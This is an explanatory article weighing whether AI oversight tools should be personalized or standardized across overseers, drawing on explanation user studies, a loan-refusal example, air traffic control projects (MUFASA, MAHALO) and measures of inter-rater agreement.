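# Should AI oversight tools be personalized to each overseer or standardized across them?

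## What in an oversight tool can be personalized or standardized?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to watch what an AI system does and to step in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and judges its effectiveness by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Several people often share the work. An operator watches individual outputs, a domain expert reviews borderline cases, a developer follows the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer checks that the organization follows the rules. Anyone with such a duty is an overseer, including a user who approves an AI agent's actions, an outside auditor or a regulator.

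Oversight tools are software that shows what an AI system did or why, or that helps an overseer judge it, such as dashboards, automatic warnings and audit logs. Many also offer explanations of why a system produced a particular output. One common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each input (an applicant's debts, a patient's age) a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates these numbers with a formula from game theory. Most readers would struggle to interpret a list of such numbers, so designers turn it into charts, sentences or comparisons with other cases. They must then choose whether to give everyone the same version or tailor versions to the people who will read them.

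### Evidence, presentation, advice and the acceptance standard

Some parts of an oversight tool can be personalized while others are standardized. *Explanation User Interfaces*, a systematic review by Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), separates generating an explanation from presenting it, a division it traces to the US defence research agency DARPA. It also reports that the field has no common, precise definition of a good explanation. Oversight adds two more parts. A tool may give advice, such as "refuse" or "check this entry first". Somebody also has to set an acceptance standard, the test that an explanation or action must pass before an overseer may approve it. So four things can be personalized or standardized: the evidence recorded, how the tool presents it, the advice, and the acceptance standard.

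A medical system called XstrAI shows how designers can pull most of these apart. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, built it to explain predictions of diabetes and stroke risk to clinicians, patients and data scientists. For each case the software stores one unchangeable record of the prediction, the SHAP values, the meaning of each feature and the limits on what a text may claim. All three audiences' texts start from that same record. For each audience, one language model plans the text, another writes it and a third reviews it. The reviewer checks five things:

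- the text stays within the record;
- it preserves the direction and relative size of the SHAP values;
- it describes the model's behaviour and makes no claim about diagnosis or causes;
- it gives no advice on treatment or lifestyle;
- its register suits the audience.

In one stroke case, the reviewer rejected a text written for a patient because it listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, when both had pushed the output the other way. That is an error whoever the reader is, but the check on register depends on the reader, since the same words can pass for a data scientist and fail for a patient. A shared standard can therefore include a requirement that refers to the reader. None of the five checks tests whether the prediction is right, so a clinician who has to act on it needs a further standard for that.

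Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, offer a way to sort such clauses. They distinguish plausibility (the explanation makes sense to the user) from fidelity (it matches the model or source it claims to represent), truthfulness (it is factually correct), domain validity (it fits accepted professional knowledge) and actionability (it supports a responsible decision). Plausibility depends on the user in a way that fidelity and truthfulness do not. Meske and colleagues allow an explanation to omit detail for the reader's sake, though less as the stakes rise, provided that what remains is accurate.

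### Fit to an individual, a role or everyone

A personalized tool fits one specific person. A role-specific tool is the same for everyone who does one job but differs between jobs, and a standardized tool is the same for all overseers. Writers use these terms loosely. *Human-Computer Interaction with Adaptable & Adaptive Motion-based Games for Health* (2020) uses "personalization" only for changes made for one specific person and "customization" for changes that may serve a whole group, and notes that related work often uses the terms differently. The distinction affects how to interpret the evidence. XstrAI writes for clinicians as a class and uses no information about any particular clinician, so its results support role-specific tools but don't test personalized ones.

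Roles are also rough categories. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) points out that a senior developer may follow low-level metrics that a new colleague cannot yet use. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which stakeholders did not always fall into clearly distinct groups.

People in the same role can disagree about what they are looking for. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked twelve students and researchers with grading experience to oversee an AI system that marked student tests, giving them 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each. Most began by regrading everything, which they found inefficient and frustrating. When they reflected on better approaches, they described different aims. Some wanted to find points that the system had awarded unjustly, one wanted to protect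 students whom it might wrongly fail, and others suggested checking whatever was easiest or most fun. The sample is too small to show how common such differences are, but a tool fitted to each of these aims would show overseers different tests, and they would catch different mistakes.

All four workshop groups designed ways to sort or group the tests, and several of these left the choice to the overseer. A tool with such controls is adaptable, meaning that it changes only when the overseer sets it, whereas an adaptive tool changes itself based on what it infers about the overseer. *AnAmeter* (2009) distinguishes the two by who starts the change. *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle Itself?* illustrates the difference with a driving simulator in which the steering response changed either when the driver pressed a button or automatically, according to the car's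 position on the road. Many products mix the two, for instance by proposing a change that the user can decline. An overseer who sets a filter knows that some cases are out of view, but an adaptive tool can hide the same cases without the overseer noticing, unless it announces the change.

### Understanding, liking, accepting and catching errors

Whether a tool fits an overseer well depends on which of at least four outcomes one measures. An overseer may understand an explanation, meaning that they can correctly work out how the system behaves. They may like the explanation, accept the output that comes with it, or use it to catch an error. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance. Researchers often measure over-reliance with planted faults, which are errors inserted on purpose to see whether overseers catch them.

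One of these outcomes can improve without the others. People can trust a system more after an explanation without understanding it any better, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes, and they can also believe they understand it when they don't. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who tested a scheduling prototype broadly welcomed its explanations, and those who found the system more explainable also trusted it more (a correlation of 0.71). But adding explanations didn't change how many recommendations they accepted or how confident they were in their decisions.

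Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured liking, acceptance and error-catching in the same study. They gave high-school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems, each with an AI system's answer, and asked which answers were correct. Half the answers were wrong. Each condition had 25 participants.

| What participants saw | Rated the explanation helpful | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
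|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | not asked | 60% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 83% | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 72% | 68% | 47% |
| The model's raw reasoning | 57% | 75% | 54% |

The explanation that people rated helpful most often also had the most over-reliance. But each condition had about a hundred judgments of wrong answers, so the gaps in the last column amount to no more than a dozen answers and could be due to chance. Participants who saw the raw reasoning showed a larger contrast. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they rated the reasoning helpful and 36% of the time when they did not, but they were no more accurate when they rated it helpful (56% against 67%).

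A tool personalized from overseers' ratings could learn to please them. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) accordingly treats which explanations users prefer and how well they perform as separate objectives.

### One refused loan

Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) used lending in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* to argue that different people need different explanations. Suppose a bank's AI system scores a loan application and recommends refusal. A loan officer must confirm or override the recommendation, and a compliance auditor later examines a sample of refusals. Both are overseers. The applicant, who wants to know what went wrong, is not an overseer but can contest the decision, and may be the only one who knows that an entry in the file is false.

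*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a numerical example of such a case. A hypothetical model scores the risk of default on a logarithmic scale, and a high score leads to refusal. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

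Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing the reasons for a refusal notice with a method related to SHAP, which splits a joint effect among the factors that cause it. Under this method, credit history and credit use get 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries instead. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either named factor would. If that figure were a clerical error, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

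The four parts of the tool could differ between these people as follows.

| | Loan officer | Compliance auditor | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence recorded | Inputs, model version, score and factor contributions | The same record, plus those of other refusals | The same record, though the bank may release only part of it |
| Presentation | Comparison with similar past applicants | A log for reconstructing the decision, and an overview of the model | A few reasons in plain language |
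| Advice | Refuse, or verify the credit-use figure first | Which refusals to examine | What to correct or improve |
| Acceptance standard | What must hold before confirming a refusal | Whether the record supports the stated reasons | None to apply, but grounds on which to contest |

Every difference in the table depends on the overseer's role. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes such differences in a bank's fraud-detection system, where compliance officers need tamper-evident logs and analysts need quick reasons for a single flagged payment. Personalization would go further by adapting to individuals within a role. The tool might define "credit use" for a trainee but not for a veteran, or show arguments on both sides to an officer who tends to approve too quickly. The stored record could be the same in every case.

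The acceptance standard is harder to vary. Suppose one officer passes a notice if it names the factors with the largest calculated shares, and a colleague passes it only if it names the factor whose correction would help most. Both could say they require accurate reasons, but the same applicant would get different reasons from each. Writing "accurate" into the bank's rules would not give them a shared standard unless someone also chose the test for accuracy. Shanklin and colleagues compare three published tests of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects the model's actual behavior, and prove that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the purpose of an explanation should guide the choice of test, though they find that in the loan case different purposes call for different ways of treating joint effects.

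### The case for each side

One reason to personalize is that understanding depends on what a person already knows. Nursing staff in German home care told Meske and colleagues that they wanted tools to adjust to a caregiver's skill and experience. Some results from Palod and colleagues also support personalizing. When participants already knew how to solve a problem, 21% of the answers they accepted after reading a summary of the model's reasoning were wrong, against 29% after reading arguments on both sides. When participants thought they might solve the problem given time, the summary did worse, with 45% wrong against 36%. The groups are small, and familiarity varied from problem to problem, so a fixed profile of each person might miss it. Still, a format that helps one reader may mislead another. Giving everyone the same tool also risks leaving them all prone to miss the same kind of error.

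The argument for standardizing is that checks are hard to compare or contest when they vary with the person doing them. If two officers disagree about the same refusal, the bank needs to know whether they judged the same information differently or saw different information. Inter-rater agreement, the extent to which different people judge the same item the same way (often corrected for chance), means little if the item changed between them. Audit reproducibility, whether a second, independent auditor following the same procedure reaches the same finding, also requires a procedure that does not depend on who carries it out. And an applicant can dispute a decision that broke a stated rule, but has little basis for disputing one that an officer upheld simply because the explanation was convincing.

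A bank could try to satisfy both arguments by personalizing the presentation and keeping the evidence and the acceptance standard the same for everyone. But presentation affects what people notice. Gaube and colleagues treat having the right information, detecting it and interpreting it correctly as separate conditions for successful monitoring. Two officers may have the same record and the same rule, but an officer whose screen puts the credit-use figure three clicks away may never apply the rule to it.

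## Does fitting a tool to the individual make oversight better?

Personalizing an oversight tool can help only if different overseers do better with different versions of it. Suppose older loan officers understand both a chart of factor contributions and a written summary less well than younger officers do. The bank then has a reason to improve its explanations, but no reason to give the two groups different ones. It would have a reason to do so if younger officers did better with the chart than with the summary, and older officers did better with the summary. Statisticians call this an interaction between person and format. Even then, the tool has to identify which format suits each person, and the match has to help people catch errors as well as please them.

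### How overseers differ

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, looked for personal characteristics that might guide such a match. They recruited 149 people online to check an AI system that flags toxic comments. For each comment, the tool showed the system's verdict, its confidence and the ten words that most influenced the verdict according to LIME, a feature-attribution method. Participants first answered questions about their personality and experience with AI. They then had 20 minutes to check as many of 100 comments as they could, and could overturn a verdict or change the weight of a word. Afterwards they rated their trust in the system and their understanding of it, then took a test of how it worked, scored out of 15.

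Only age and openness (curiosity and readiness for new ideas) were related to the test score, both negatively. A participant 20 years older than another scored about one point lower on average. Age and the five personality traits together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, and none of the models reliably predicted trust or how much people engaged with the explanations. Nimmo and colleagues doubt even the openness result, because their ten-item questionnaire measures that trait poorly. They conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and that researchers should study larger differences, such as those between data scientists and regulators, before trying to personalize.

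This is good evidence against choosing explanations by someone's age, gender or personality. It is weaker evidence against personalization in general, because everyone saw the same kind of explanation, so the study could not detect whether some participants would have done better with a different kind. Participants also varied little in expertise, and none rated their experience with AI above 6 on a scale from 0 to 10.

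Studies that do vary the explanation often find that people differ in what they value. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of explanation in written scenarios such as a refused loan. Some explanations gave every cause of the decision, while others compared the applicant with somebody else or with the applicant's own past. The kinds participants valued depended on the person and the type of decision. But the participants rated explanations of decisions about imaginary people and had no errors to find.

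A tool could be fitted to how a person behaves instead of to their personality or taste. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had online participants choose medicines for sick aliens, a logic puzzle with all the necessary information on the screen. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20%. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that a participant followed.

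In the larger of two experiments, with 316 participants, people who had received recommendations were split into two equal groups, over-reliers and the rest. A person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten. If the groups were the same size in both periods, the published test statistics imply that this prediction was right for a little over two people in three, compared with one in two for guessing.

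Personality again did little to predict over-reliance. Neither the five standard traits nor need for cognition, a person's enjoyment of effortful thinking, was a statistically significant predictor. Swaroop and colleagues note that an earlier study found a link with need for cognition, and that their own short questionnaires gave noisy measurements. So over-reliance looks like an individual trait in the limited sense that people who over-rely early in a session tend to do so later in it. It is unknown whether this tendency lasts beyond the session or carries over to other tasks, and it may not persist when working conditions change. In the smaller experiment, behaviour in a first block without a timer did not predict over-reliance in the later blocks, most of which had one, although that comparison included only 41 people.

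The same data hint that the best way to present a recommendation depends on the person, as it must for personalization to help. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle, while others saw it only after giving their own answer. A mixed group got one of these versions, or no recommendation, at random for each puzzle. On hard puzzles under time pressure, over-reliers in the mixed group were 55% accurate when they saw the recommendation with the puzzle and 70% accurate when they had to answer first. The rest of that group did about equally well either way, and were faster when they saw the recommendation with the puzzle.

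Swaroop and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. The mixed group under time pressure had only about 45 members before the split, and nobody has shown from these data that a tool that switches between the two versions would work. If the result holds, though, a designer could get the whole gain in accuracy without personalizing anything, by making everyone give their own answer first on the hard puzzles. This would take more time, since puzzles in the same group took 66 seconds on average when people had to answer first and 43 seconds when they didn't. In this experiment, then, the benefit of personalizing the tool would be that careful people could work faster.

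### Preferred formats and useful formats

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* tested a tool that does switch. Participants steered a simulated self-driving car through an unfamiliar city. At every junction, an AI assistant suggested a turn and explained why, using a sentence, a highlighted image of the scene or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The researchers had marked these with an irrelevant reason, such as the weather, and taught participants to look for such reasons.

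In a first study, 30 people used each format in turn. On average they preferred sentences, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with highlighted images. Decision trees were slow and unpopular, but people using them were less likely to follow one mistake immediately with another. People did not perform best with the format they preferred.

Early data had led the same group to a stronger conclusion, that personalization is crucial. In *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) reported that over a quarter of their first 17 participants did best with a format other than sentences, and that several did worst with the format they liked most. But each person saw a limited number of wrong suggestions in each format, so some people would seem to do best with an unusual format by luck alone. To show that the differences were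 real, the researchers would have needed to retest the same people and find the same best format for each.

Their next step was a tool that chose a format for each person at each junction. It kept two records for every participant: which formats they had asked not to see again, and which had led them into wrong turns. From each record it calculated a set of probabilities for showing the three formats, and then it blended the two sets:

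probability of a format = λ × (probability based on preference) + (1 − λ) × (probability based on performance)

The weight λ depended on a neural network that predicted which way the participant was about to turn. If the network gave the correct turn a probability of 0.9, λ was 0.9 and the tool mostly followed the participant's taste. If the network gave a wrong turn a probability of 0.8, λ was 0.2 and the tool mostly chose whatever had helped that participant before.

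Sixty people took part in the second study. Each used the blended tool and one of four alternatives, so each comparison had about 15 people if the groups were equal.

| The alternative | Wrong suggestions accepted, compared with the blended tool |
|---|---|
| Format chosen only by the person's preference | More |
| Format chosen at random | More |
| Format chosen only by the person's performance | No significant difference |
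| Sentences for everyone | No significant difference |

Participants gave more positive feedback to the version based only on preference while they were using it, but they followed more of its wrong suggestions and took longer routes.

The last row matters more for the choice between personalized and standardized tools because it compares the blended tool with one good format for everyone, which is what a sensible organization would standardize on. The blended tool showed no advantage in that comparison, though with so few people, a modest difference in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The researchers describe the random version as having no personalization, but its format changes unpredictably at every junction, so it doesn't represent a realistic standardized tool.

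The researchers argue that their method would still be valuable where nobody knows the best format in advance, because it would make a preliminary study unnecessary. But they trained the network partly on data from their own preliminary study, which weakens the argument. The tool also had information on the correct turn at every junction, which it used to count mistakes and judge when one was likely. An oversight tool doesn't have the equivalent information about an AI system's outputs, and if it did, it could show the overseer which ones were wrong.

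### MUFASA and controllers' own solutions

Two European projects in air traffic control, MUFASA and MAHALO, personalized the advice itself. Controllers watch for conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close. A conflict usually has several safe solutions. One controller might turn the first aircraft behind the second, while another might turn the second and leave the first alone. Software that recommends a solution can imitate one controller's style. The researchers use the term "strategic conformance" for how closely the software's solution matches the controller's own.

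In MUFASA, described by Westin (2017) in *Strategic Conformance*, sixteen experienced controllers worked through simulated traffic in which, unknown to them, the same conflict came up four times. In a later session, they received recommendations from what they took to be an automated system. Half were disguised replays of their own solutions to the conflict, and half were a colleague's different but safe solutions.

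Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than a colleague's, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. But they still rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (23.8%), as TU Delft reported in *MUFASA 2*, its page on the follow-up project.

To find out why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran further simulations with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015). They examined three possible reasons: that controllers are inconsistent, that they distrust automation, and that the display made the advice hard to understand.

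Whether a controller seemed consistent depended on how the solution was described. Across four repetitions of the same conflict, seven people always steered the aircraft they were controlling behind the other one, four always steered it in front, and three did each twice. Most were therefore consistent by that description, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A tool that copies a person's exact commands may therefore copy details that vary from day to day and miss the principle behind them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggest that MUFASA may have defined its controllers' styles wrongly for this reason.

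The evidence on distrust was too limited to support a conclusion. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 recommendations, whether the researchers attributed them to a human or a machine. Two respondents reported accepting recommendations without agreeing with them, and one commented that there was "no reason to distrust them".

In total, the nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 recommendations in their own style (77.8%) and 12 of 18 in a colleague's (66.7%), a difference that was not statistically significant. A more informative display did not change how often they accepted recommendations, though they said it made the advice easier to understand.

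The researchers had told participants that every recommendation would resolve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. Given that instruction, a controller could reasonably accept every recommendation without failing at oversight.

### MAHALO's three kinds of advice

MAHALO replaced replays with machine learning and added a comparison that MUFASA lacked. Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report on two simulations, one in Italy and one in Sweden. Thirty-four controllers took part, and the researchers analysed data from 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller received three kinds of advice:

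- personal advice, which imitated that controller's own solutions;
- group advice, which imitated the controllers in the study as a whole;
- optimized advice, which ignored their preferences and aimed to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

Each kind came with three levels of explanation. The simplest showed only a line for the recommended heading. The next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The fullest also added text giving the system's target distance between the two aircraft. Each controller completed 18 runs, covering all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios.

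Weeks earlier, the same controllers had solved six scenarios six times each without assistance. Westin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 12 novices that gave some reason to expect such data to capture a person's style, because models trained on one person predicted that person's solutions better than models trained on everybody's data. In MAHALO, however, six solutions per scenario were too few for the personal models to learn reliably, so the researchers themselves looked for patterns in each controller's solutions and built the personal advice from those. A few controllers had been highly consistent, but most had varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how much distance they left.

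The results differed from one scenario to the next.

| Simulation and scenario | Which advice controllers agreed with more | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimized, over personal and group | Controllers altered the planned distance between aircraft least with optimized advice |
| Italy, B | Depended on the explanation: more detail raised agreement with group advice and lowered it with the other two | Workload varied with the kind of advice, but no two kinds differed reliably |
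| Sweden, A | Personal and optimized, over group | Controllers responded faster to personal than to group advice |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group, over optimized | Controllers altered the planned distance most with optimized advice |

Personal advice did well in both Swedish scenarios, though optimized advice matched it on agreement in one and group advice matched it in the other. In Italy, personal advice did worse than optimized advice in scenario A. The ratings suggest this was because the personal advice imitated the controllers poorly, since they judged the optimized advice to be closer to how they would have solved the conflict. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a more accurate imitation would do.

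The optimized advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy it came about 20 seconds into the scenario and aimed to keep the aircraft roughly 7 nautical miles apart. In Sweden it came after more than a minute and a half and aimed for about 10.5 nautical miles, a larger gap than most controllers in the study preferred. The Swedish controllers who cut that distance did so because they thought it was excessive. These simulations cannot show whether controllers want advice in their own style or just advice that leaves a sensible gap.

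Westin and colleagues also divided the controllers into two groups by how close their usual distance was to the one the optimized advice aimed for. They compared the groups' reactions to that advice on each measure, in each scenario and at each level of explanation, which makes 84 possible comparisons. Eleven were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about four, and in ten of the eleven the controllers with the closer preference reacted more favourably. The comparisons overlap, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it raises the possibility that adjusting one number, the target distance, for each controller would provide much of the benefit of a full personal model.

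The explanations did not make advice more acceptable overall. If anything, controllers reacted less favourably when they saw more detail. Westin and colleagues think the text made it easier to notice when the system was aiming for a distance the controller would not have chosen. They add that a good explanation should lower acceptance when the advice is poor, and that its purpose is an informed decision. The same test is right for oversight, so a drop in acceptance after a fuller explanation could be a success or a failure, depending on whether the rejected advice was poor.

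### What the designers recommended

Westin and colleagues nonetheless conclude that personalization makes an advisory system more acceptable and easier to work with. Their table of results supports this for Sweden at best. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) are more cautious in the project's later guidelines, published in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*. They write that giving advice in the controller's exact style should not be the main objective. They recommend that a system look for the best solution, adjust it to the individual where feasible and appropriate, and explain itself when it goes against the person's preference.

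Cocchioni and colleagues suggest studying a hybrid in which controllers adjust certain settings, such as the distance between aircraft, within limits, while the system optimizes everything else. They also want designers to check personalized systems against performance targets, because a system that imitates one person could make air traffic control as a whole less efficient. These precautions are sensible, but the project did not test the hybrid. The data also don't fully support some of the guidelines. According to one, advice in the group's style brings no benefit in acceptance or agreement, but Swedish controllers in scenario B agreed with group advice significantly more than with optimized advice.

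For oversight, the most questionable guideline is that personalized systems need less explanation. Cocchioni and colleagues reason that controllers do not need to know why a system recommends something as long as it is "doing the right thing". In the simulations, the sign of this was the controller's agreement. But an overseer can agree with a wrong recommendation, and is less likely to discover the mistake if the tool omits its reasons whenever the overseer agrees.

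Personalized advice could also make teamwork harder by reinforcing each person's own style. Westin, Borst and Hilburn point out that controllers hand traffic over to one another, and that the person taking over has to understand what the previous controller was doing and why. Westin's thesis suggests that some workplaces, including aircraft flight decks, may do better with tools that encourage people to work alike.

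### Accepting advice and catching bad advice

MAHALO collected seven measures:

- whether the controller accepted or changed the advice;
- how far they agreed with it;
- how closely it resembled their own solution;
- how well they felt they understood it;
- their workload;
- their response time;
- how much they altered the planned distance between the aircraft.

None of these measures tested whether controllers caught bad advice. The researchers planted no faults, so accepting everything would not have shown up as a mistake. Even the last measure compares the controller's solution with the system's, not with a correct one.

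Acceptance can rise even as controllers catch far fewer errors, especially when errors are rare. In an invented example, 5% of an adviser's recommendations are unsafe. With a standard version, controllers accept 75% of the safe recommendations and 40% of the unsafe ones. With a personalized version, they accept 85% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones. Overall acceptance rises from about 73% to about 85%, which would look like a clear success in a study like MAHALO, but the share of unsafe recommendations that controllers reject falls from 60% to 20%.

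Nobody knows whether real controllers would behave like this, and there are plausible arguments both ways. Familiar advice might take less effort to check. If a tool normally steers aircraft behind one another, as its user does, a recommendation to pass in front will stand out, and the user will have more attention left to judge it. This could help when traffic is heavy.

But a tool that imitates a person will also imitate that person's mistakes. Suppose a controller habitually forgets to check for a third aircraft beyond the two in conflict. Advice modelled on that controller's past solutions will leave out the third aircraft too, and it will look right to the controller. Westin, Borst and Hilburn acknowledge that strategic conformance is no guide to the quality of a decision and will sometimes reproduce human errors. An optimized system or a colleague would probably make different mistakes.

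Personalization may also lead people to trust a system more than its record justifies. Westin warns that personalized systems can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how reliable they are, and treats this as an ethical question for designers. Yet Westin, Borst and Hilburn also propose using this effect deliberately. A new system would first imitate each controller, then gradually move towards better solutions once the controller trusted it. The controller would learn from solutions that were better, but would also more readily accept ones that weren't. Advice that fits a person closely may also shift their decisions without their noticing.

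Repeating MUFASA's experiment with some unsafe recommendations could settle much of this. Researchers would again give controllers a mixture of their own solutions and a colleague's, but would make some of each unsafe, for example by adding an aircraft that the old solution does not avoid. They would then count how many safe and unsafe recommendations from each source the controllers rejected. Because every controller would receive recommendations from both sources, differences in skill between controllers would cancel out. Researchers could no longer tell controllers that all the advice is safe.

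Unlike the aviation projects, the simulated driving and alien medicine experiments measured how often people followed wrong advice, which oversight is meant to prevent. Their results are less encouraging for personalization than MUFASA's. The driving study found no gain over one good format for everyone. The medicine study found a possible gain for people who over-rely on advice, but a common rule could also have produced it. Both studies used untrained participants and artificial errors, so neither closely models a professional at work.

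### Whether overseers know what helps them

Adjustable settings like those Cocchioni and colleagues suggest leave the choice to the overseer. That works for preferences, since people know what distance between aircraft they are comfortable with. Westin, Borst and Hilburn also found that controllers had some insight into their own habits, since those who rated themselves as more consistent tended to be so. But to adjust a tool to catch more errors, overseers need a sense of when their own checking is failing.

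In a study by Nimmo and colleagues, people's ratings of how well they understood a system for checking toxic comments were unrelated to their scores on a test of that understanding (a correlation of 0.01). Those who felt they understood more also tended to trust the system more, though the correlation was weak (0.20), and trust was unrelated to actual understanding. If the tool had offered a button for a fuller explanation, the people who most needed one would have been no more likely than anyone else to feel they needed it.

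In the driving study, participants' feedback depended on when they gave it. While driving, they asked for more of the formats they liked, but afterwards they tended to say that the blended tool had suited their preferences better than the one that had followed their requests. The researchers think people cared most about reaching the destination. Drivers could judge the tools by that standard because a wrong turn soon led to a roadblock. A loan officer who wrongly confirms a refusal gets no such signal and may go years without learning of the mistake.

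An adaptive tool doesn't rely on overseers to know their own weaknesses, but it does need data on the errors they miss. A bank could collect this data by planting faults in the cases its officers review. If it found that one officer misses wrong dates and another misses inconsistent incomes, it could adjust each officer's tool or redesign the display for everyone. The number of planted faults limits how precisely it can make these changes. If an officer misses two faults out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true miss rate runs from about 3% to 56%. Ten faults would therefore be too few to tell a careful officer from a careless one, let alone to show which of three formats suits each of them best.

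## How much do people disagree about whether an explanation is good enough?

Two loan officers may apply the same rule to the same refusal notice, and one may approve it while the other sends it back. The applicant's treatment then depends on who reviews the notice. Such disagreement could be a reason to personalize oversight tools, if people need different explanations. It could equally mean that the rule is too vague to apply, or that some officers aren't reading carefully.

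### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two people agree, but this can be high even when neither is paying attention. Two officers who each approve 90% of notices at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by working out how much agreement chance would produce, given how often each person approves:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

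A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose two overseers judge 100 explanations. Both approve 60, both reject 10, and each approves 15 that the other rejects, so they agree on 70%. Each approves 75, so if their verdicts were unrelated, both would approve 56.25% (0.75 × 0.75) and both would reject 6.25% (0.25 × 0.25). Chance agreement is therefore 62.5%, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20. This is poor agreement, as each overseer approves 15 of the 25 explanations that the other rejects.

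Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the same two people agreed on 70% of the explanations but each approved only half of them, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.40. Kappa values from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable, and a value can be low partly because nearly all the explanations deserve the same verdict.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance-expected disagreement, and it can count ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. For the example above, it is also about 0.20. Researchers describe the same values differently. *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022) follows a convention in which values above 0.60 are "substantial" and values above 0.80 are "almost perfect", while Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, calls 0.64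 "moderate" and 0.84 "substantial".

### Forecasters rating each other's reasons

In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) could check whether highly rated explanations came with better judgments, because they used a forecasting tournament in which the answers eventually became known. Most studies of explanation ratings cannot check this. From 2011 to 2015, participants estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events and often wrote down their reasons. In the final season, the organizers showed some of these rationales to other forecasters, who rated their usefulness from 1 to 5.

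The raters' agreement was low, even though they had all made forecasts on the same questions and used the same checklist of good forecasting practice, which covered habits such as comparing an event with similar past cases. Among 850 pairs of raters who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the average kappa was 0.24. When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, above the midpoint or not, the pairs agreed on 68.6% of rationales and kappa fell to 0.12. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced roughly 64% agreement, so the raters did slightly worse than the two overseers in the invented example.

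Karvetski and colleagues then compared the average rating of each of 5,190 rationales with the accuracy of the accompanying forecast, relative to the median of the forecasts just before it. The correlation was 0.07. Ratings correlated much more strongly (0.62) with the length of the rationale, measured as the square root of its word count, although length had almost nothing to do with accuracy. Raters rewarded many of the right things, such as citing facts, but gave them the wrong weights. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a poor forecast after accounting for other features, but it barely affected the ratings.

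As an alternative, the researchers wrote descriptions of 60 reasoning patterns, including the use of past frequencies, oversimplification and extreme confidence. The language model GPT-4o scored each rationale 0, 1 or 2 on every pattern. A statistical model fitted to the three earlier seasons combined these scores into a single score, which had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy in the final season.

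The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers had chosen the weights to predict accuracy, whereas the raters were judging usefulness. The language model was also given each forecaster's probability, which the raters did not see, and one of the most informative markers was whether the rationale matched that probability.

Human judgment looks better in a later dataset. It contains 42,809 rationales for questions that resolved in summer 2025, and raters said how helpful each one was in updating their own forecasts. The researchers applied the markers with the weights from the old tournament.

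| Correlation with accuracy | Human ratings | Reasoning markers |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts, tournament | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Single forecasts, later dataset | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Forecasters' averages, tournament | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Forecasters' averages, later dataset | 0.33 | 0.46 |

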